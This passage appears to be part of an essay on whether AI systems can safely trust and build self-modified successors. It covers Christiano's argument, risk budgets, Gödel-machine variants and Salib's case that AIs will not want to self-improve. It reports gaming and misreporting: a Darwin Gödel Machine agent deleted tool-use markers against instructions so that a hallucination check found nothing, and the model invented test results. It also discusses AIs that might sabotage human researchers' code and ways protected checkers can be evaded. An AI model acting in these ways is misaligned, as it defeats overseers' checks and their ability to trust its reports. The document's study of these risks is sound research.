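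Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the MIRI announcement, she argued that research was still what the organisation did best in the medium and long term. She wanted it to do more experimental work and to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards.

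## Can the problem be left until advanced AI exists?

Christiano helped to obtain MIRI's first results on reflection, but he came to doubt that anyone needed to solve the problem of self-modification in advance. He gave his reasons in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital. He took the problem to be how to build an agent that pursues some goal, is willing to modify itself, and will very probably pursue the same goal afterwards. His argument goes like this:

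1. Suppose we have built an agent A that shares our values and reasons as well as we do. For any quantity, whether in mathematics or in the world, A's estimate is as good as ours.
2. A considers creating an agent B, which may be a new design or a later version of A.
3. How well things would go if B existed is one more quantity for A to estimate.
4. A will not predictably set this estimate too high or too low. If B has the same values, A will see that B's existence tends to be good.
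5. A will therefore give B's existence the right weight when it decides whether to create B.

A never has to prove that B's conclusions are true. Christiano inferred that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, since an AI that could not judge its successors would lack part of human-level reasoning. If they had not solved it by then, he thought they could safely hand it to the human-level AI.

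The argument shows that A would judge successors at least as well as people would, but not that A would judge them well, because people have no experience of judging machines more capable than themselves. Christiano argues that we lose nothing by leaving the judgement to A, provided that A fits the description in the first step.

### Tens of changes or billions

MIRI's supporters had imagined an AI that makes billions of small changes to itself, each of which needs to be almost certainly safe. Christiano thought this number misleading and wrote that in the most extreme case we should think about "tens" of changes. Ten changes that each make an AI 30 per cent more efficient multiply its efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14. If the AI is doing most of the work of designing AI, its earlier designs are then obsolete, and a far better designer can handle later changes.

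The difference matters a great deal if the risks are independent:

| Number of changes | Chance that all go well if each has a 1% risk | Largest risk per change that keeps the total below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 82% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 89 | 41% | 1 in 8,900 |
| 1 billion | Practically zero | 1 in 100 billion |

Ordinary engineering can sometimes achieve a risk of one in 1,000, but hardly one in 100 billion. The third row comes from an objection by one reader of the essay, who thought 30 per cent was a large gain for a single change to machine-learning software. If each change gains only 3 per cent, an AI needs 89 changes to become nearly 14 times as efficient.

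Christiano proposed that an AI collect small changes and install them together. An AI that waits until it has assembled a 30 per cent gain works at its old speed in the meantime, which is at least 77 per cent (1/1.3) of the speed it could have had.

Installing small changes in a batch would not reduce the total risk if each carried an independent risk. Christiano replied that related changes tend to fail together, and that ordinary software has a vast number of small parts without being almost certain to fail. The old version can also test a batch thoroughly as a single unit. So whether the tests would catch a dangerous fault matters more than the number of small changes.

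He expected that they usually would, because a dangerous fault would have to be very specific. It would have to change the program's goal and give the program a reason to hide the change, while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended. Several supervisory systems would also have to miss it at once. Earlier versions could watch their successors at work, and might even be able to monitor how a successor calculated when deception would help it.

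This reasoning fits a program with an explicitly written goal that an error could corrupt. It fits neural networks less well, because their goals come from training and nobody can look them up to check whether they have changed.

### A budget for risk

Yudkowsky preferred proof to repeated testing because the risks of testing add up over many changes. The total need not reach near-certain disaster if each new change is allowed a smaller risk than the last. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required.

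Their system compares each proposed new version with the current one on fresh test cases. It adopts the new version only if the evidence would be very unlikely had there been no improvement. "Very unlikely" gets stricter with every attempt. If the total budget is 5 per cent, attempt number k may use

5% / (k × (k + 1)).

The first attempt gets an error allowance of 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the third 0.42 per cent. The allowances never total more than 5 per cent, so the chance of ever adopting a version that is no better stays below 5 per cent, however many attempts the system makes.

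Stricter tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. If a new version really scores 10 percentage points higher and we want a 90 per cent chance of recognising this, then by Wu and colleagues' formula about 2,400 comparisons are enough on the first attempt and about 9,900 on the millionth. A gain of one percentage point needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the system will almost certainly stop accepting changes at some point. This is a little like the agent that started at T+7 and ran out of levels, except that this system can continue if it can gather stronger evidence.

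In one experiment, the system chose settings for a numerical calculation. When it adopted every change that looked good on eight test cases, it made at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the risk budget, it made no bad changes in 2,000 runs and reached a slightly better final result, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at the same 5 per cent level also led to no bad changes, and took fewer comparisons than the budget. In another set of experiments, the budget prevented some useless changes but also rejected useful ones, so the systems that used it ended up worse.

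The method addresses Yudkowsky's arithmetic but does not provide the assurance he wanted. It limits the risk of adopting a version that is no better *on average* on test cases drawn from a known source. A new version could score higher on average and still do something catastrophic in one case in a million, and Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover such losses. The guarantee also does not cover changes in what the system is scored on or situations unlike the tests.

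### Gödel machines without proofs

Other researchers have built self-modifying programs with no overall guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent studies records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement to itself, and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects.

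An outer program keeps every new agent that can still edit code. It chooses which agent will modify itself next, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. It could now, for example, edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The language model did not change during these rounds. When Zhang and colleagues substituted a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent and the improved agent 59.5 per cent, so the improvements did not depend on the original model.

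The Löbian obstacle does not arise here, because no agent has to approve its successor. The outer program keeps successors even when they do worse. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Keeping a bad agent is harmless while it is stored in an archive and run in a sealed environment, but it would be a poor policy if the agent had replaced its parent in the outside world.

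Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Their machine therefore evaluates an agent by the scores of its descendants, the later versions produced through self-modification. The original Gödel machine, defined by co-author Schmidhuber, evaluates a rewrite by everything that would follow from it. Wang and colleagues show that knowing exactly how well an agent's descendants would do is enough to reproduce that machine. In practice, they have to estimate this from the descendants they have already tested.

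This suggests that Christiano's third step is harder than it sounds, because the value of creating B includes the value of whatever B goes on to create, and a test of B alone can miss most of that value.

### Keeping one level fixed

Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents modify the outer program, but they suggested allowing it in future work. Keeping part of a system fixed is an obvious way to avoid the question of self-trust, and people on the forum LessWrong have proposed it several times.

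In his argument with MIRI's supporters, Steinhardt described one way to check a self-modification by proof. The method divides the possible states of the world into a limited number of groups and records which groups could lead to which, including any transition that is in doubt. A computer can then check every path through the resulting diagram. An AI would have to choose successors simple enough to check this way, but Steinhardt pointed out that such methods had worked well on quite complex software. The workshop participant who answered him thought they would not extend to programs that write further programs, which might eventually run on hardware the AI had found for itself.

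Another commenter asked readers to imagine an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm inside a box. The box also contains a puppy and a red button that kills it. A perfectly debugged safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI can also rewrite its own program, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the module would really stop the AI from replacing a slow sorting algorithm with a faster one.

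The safety module need not refuse the change of sorting method, because it can prove that both methods give the same output for every list. It doesn't have to assume that its own proofs are true in general to do this. The theorem prover Milawa can compare a new proof checker with the old one in much the same way. The difficulty starts when the AI proposes a new safety module that would allow plans the old one rejects because it is too strict. Keeping the old module forever avoids this difficulty, but then the AI never gets better at judging what is safe.

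A more recent commenter suggested that research on tiling should assume a fixed "meta level", meaning a learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI it trains becomes very powerful. This might make it easier to show that the AI will have a desirable property. A researcher who works on tiling replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. But he doubted that fixing the algorithm would be enough, because without understanding how a trained system works, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own opinions about self-improvement.

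One experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows a simpler way a fixed checker can fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues wanted the machine to correct this. They had the agent's code put special markers in its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. A hidden function searched for such cases and scored each agent.

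One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that produced the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking function had nothing to find. The model could still invent results. The agent had never seen or altered the checking function, but it controlled the records that the function read.

Wu and colleagues try to prevent this by putting the evaluator, the test data and the record of the risk budget out of reach of any proposed change. Any change to these parts needs a separate justification. Fallenstein thought a small protected layer like this, which only people could modify, might be adequate for an AI that helps programmers. But Fallenstein found it very problematic for an AI that acts in the world, because it assumes a sharp boundary between the AI and everything else.

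Some later systems keep fewer parts fixed. The version in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also modify the procedure it uses to propose and apply modifications, which people wrote by hand for the original machine. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) mentions a "Red Queen" Gödel machine, in which a reviewer evolves together with the agents it reviews, although a standard benchmark still tests the agents afterwards. Systems that can change more of the judging are closer to the situation that MIRI studied.

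### Can an AI correct its own standards?

Christiano considered another objection, which does not depend on the number of changes. Suppose an AI's designers leave out some pattern of reasoning that people accept. The AI will regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that also reject it, so the omission could become permanent. For example, an agent that believed only what PA proves would never accept that all Goodstein sequences end, and would have no reason to build a successor that did.

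He thought an effective reasoner would escape this trap. A reasoner that wants to predict well will provisionally adopt any pattern of reasoning that leads to correct predictions, and this applies to the laws of arithmetic as much as to the laws of nature. People have argued about the rules of logic and revised them to fit the facts. They also have no axiom that they are trustworthy, and trust themselves as far as experience supports it.

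In Christiano's view, an agent treats its own judgement as it would a wise colleague's, as evidence that is sometimes strong but that other evidence can outweigh. For example, if he learns that he gives a statement a probability of 49 per cent, and also learns that the statement is true, he starts to believe it. He concluded that methods for "licensing" the creation of successors were unpromising unless they improved an agent's predictions.

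Later work on logical induction partly supports him. A logical inductor comes to trust, within limits, theories stronger than its own. But an inductor that starts with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" never drops it, even though experience corrects its testable predictions.

Better prediction also may not correct how an agent makes decisions. Two agents can agree on how likely the closed box in Newcomb's problem is to contain $1 million, given each choice, and still disagree about whether to take both boxes. Looking inside the box will not settle their disagreement. An AI that began with a bad decision rule could therefore predict very well and still keep the rule, unless following the rule led the AI to replace it.

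### Does the first AI already have to be trustworthy?

Fallenstein (2014), in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, accepted most of Christiano's plan, provided the first AI also had a clean design that its makers understood. Fallenstein imagined this AI making ten or twenty improvements of about 30 per cent each, for a total gain of about 13 times after ten or 190 times after twenty. Each version would watch the next one work before handing over to it. If the old version noticed the new one planning to deceive it, or reasoning badly, it could shut the new one down and fix the fault. The last version would be much better than people at designing ways to reason, and could find one reliable enough for the faster and more radical changes that would follow.

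Fallenstein doubted that people could build the first AI in time and have good reason to trust it. They would need to know that it was pursuing the goals they intended, and that it would reason well about problems unlike any they had tested. Formal proof can provide such confidence for some work. If an AI writes a database program, it can use guesswork to choose the methods and then prove that the finished program meets its specification. No similar technique exists for the kind of thinking that Christiano's plan leaves to the AI, such as deciding whether to accept a new axiom or noticing that a familiar way of reasoning has stopped working.

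Yudkowsky worried mainly about the AI's goals. Fallenstein reported that Yudkowsky at first thought that if an AI proved fifty interesting theorems, and leading mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful, its reasoning would probably remain sound through everything that followed. Fallenstein answered that theorems would not test every kind of reasoning the AI needed. An AI may discover that the concepts in its goal do not match how the world works, or may have to stop treating itself as separate from its surroundings. It is also impossible to observe a hundred AIs improving themselves beyond human level and count how many turned out well. According to Fallenstein, this changed Yudkowsky's mind significantly.

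Fallenstein suggested broader tests, such as planting bad rules of reasoning in an AI's memory to see whether it would find and reject them, or checking whether it would move from PA to PA plus "PA is consistent". An AI might pass all of these tests and still fail in the real world. People are some evidence that a mind can cope with very strange surroundings, but natural selection may have made people unusually robust.

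Christiano agreed that the main difficulty was to build an AI with the right goals, but he was less convinced that research on self-modification would help with it. This seems to be his most damaging objection. His critics showed that his plan needs a trustworthy first AI, but they did not show that removing the Löbian obstacle would produce one. MIRI had a more general reason for starting early. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, designing an aligned AI has theoretical prerequisites beyond those for designing a misaligned one. If that is right, a misaligned AI may well come first, and it could not be trusted to solve the problem. This argument does not settle whether a theory of self-trust is one of those prerequisites.

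Readers of the essay also objected that an AI very good at programming and mathematics might do most of the work of designing AI before it could weigh risks as well as a person. One of them called this a "competence gap", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Christiano accepted that abilities would be uneven, but he thought it would be surprising if an AI understood why other AIs would be effective and could not understand the same thing about itself. The troubling case would be an AI that understood why it was capable but not why it was motivated to do the right things, which he considered unlikely.

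### What AI has already taken over

By late 2026 the handover had begun, and nobody had established that the AI systems involved met Christiano's first condition. METR, an independent evaluator, studied internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

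Christiano anticipated something like this in his 2014 exchange with Fallenstein, where he wrote that he would not be surprised if AI took over the great majority of tasks in AI research long before it was broadly human-level. But it makes his plan harder to carry out as he described it, because developers hand over one task after another instead of handing the whole problem, at a single moment, to an AI they have good reason to trust. The METR estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where success is easiest to check, so it does not show that AI is getting better at the same rate at judging which successors are safe.

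It may also be difficult to take the work back from AI. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have no good alternative to return to. They may also be unsure how well things are going.

The case for waiting is much stronger when the work consists of proving theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).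 Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

People could accept the result without trusting Claude or reading 17 million lines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this arrangement in 2013, in which an untrusted system makes suggestions and a trusted one checks them, but no one could have tried it on this scale then. The result suggests that an AI could now settle many of the technical questions that occupied MIRI's workshops, once someone had stated them precisely. Postponing those questions in 2013 would have saved researchers a good deal of work.

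Stating the questions is harder to postpone. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means and can write it in a few lines. Nobody has written a comparably precise statement of the claim that a neural network will pursue its designers' goals, or axioms from which one might prove it. Zhang and colleagues mention a much smaller question of this kind, which is whether a coding agent would benefit from an extra tool for running tests. The tool may confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained. A better theorem prover does not help with this, because there is no theory of how the model will react. The Lean proof therefore does little to bring back Schmidhuber's original machine.

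### Would an AI build a successor at all?

Christiano argues that A will approve of B if B shares A's values. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would usually expect its successor to have different values, and would therefore prefer not to create it. He thinks the reasons people have to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI considering whether to improve itself.

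He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paper clips. It always made them by bending metal, and it came to value the bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting the clips is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a dangerous failure that will use up the metal.

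Real systems do learn goals that differ from what their training rewarded. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

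An AI of this kind could not simply copy its real goal into a successor, because the goal would be spread across billions of numbers that it could not interpret. Even an exact copy might be a threat. If the AI's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will also aim to do the bending itself, and the two will compete. MIRI's proof-based parent rejected exact copies because it could not prove that their conclusions were true, whereas Salib's AI may understand its copy perfectly and reject it because their goals conflict.

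Salib argues that what an AI will do depends on the order in which it learns to recognise this danger, improve itself, and align a successor with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders and expects AI to gain these abilities in the order listed here, from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human abilities, at least if the AI systems can influence it. They might even cooperate to slow down human researchers, for example by adding errors to their code.

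METR's estimate points to faster progress instead, but it does not refute Salib, because people decide whether to train Anthropic's models and he explicitly excludes AI that people use as a tool for improving AI. He also warned that people could go past the plateau by themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine is not a good test either. Its agents rewrote themselves whenever the program called on them, but the language model that drove them stayed the same. One reader of Salib's argument thought that an AI with the narrow task of improving a piece of software that happened to be its own might never connect the task with its own interests.

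Salib presents his conclusion as mostly good news, because a pause would give people time to solve alignment first. It is less encouraging for anyone who plans to leave the problem to an AI that does not already share our values. Once such an AI solved alignment, it would no longer have a reason to hold back from improving itself, and Salib expects it would align its successors with its own goals.
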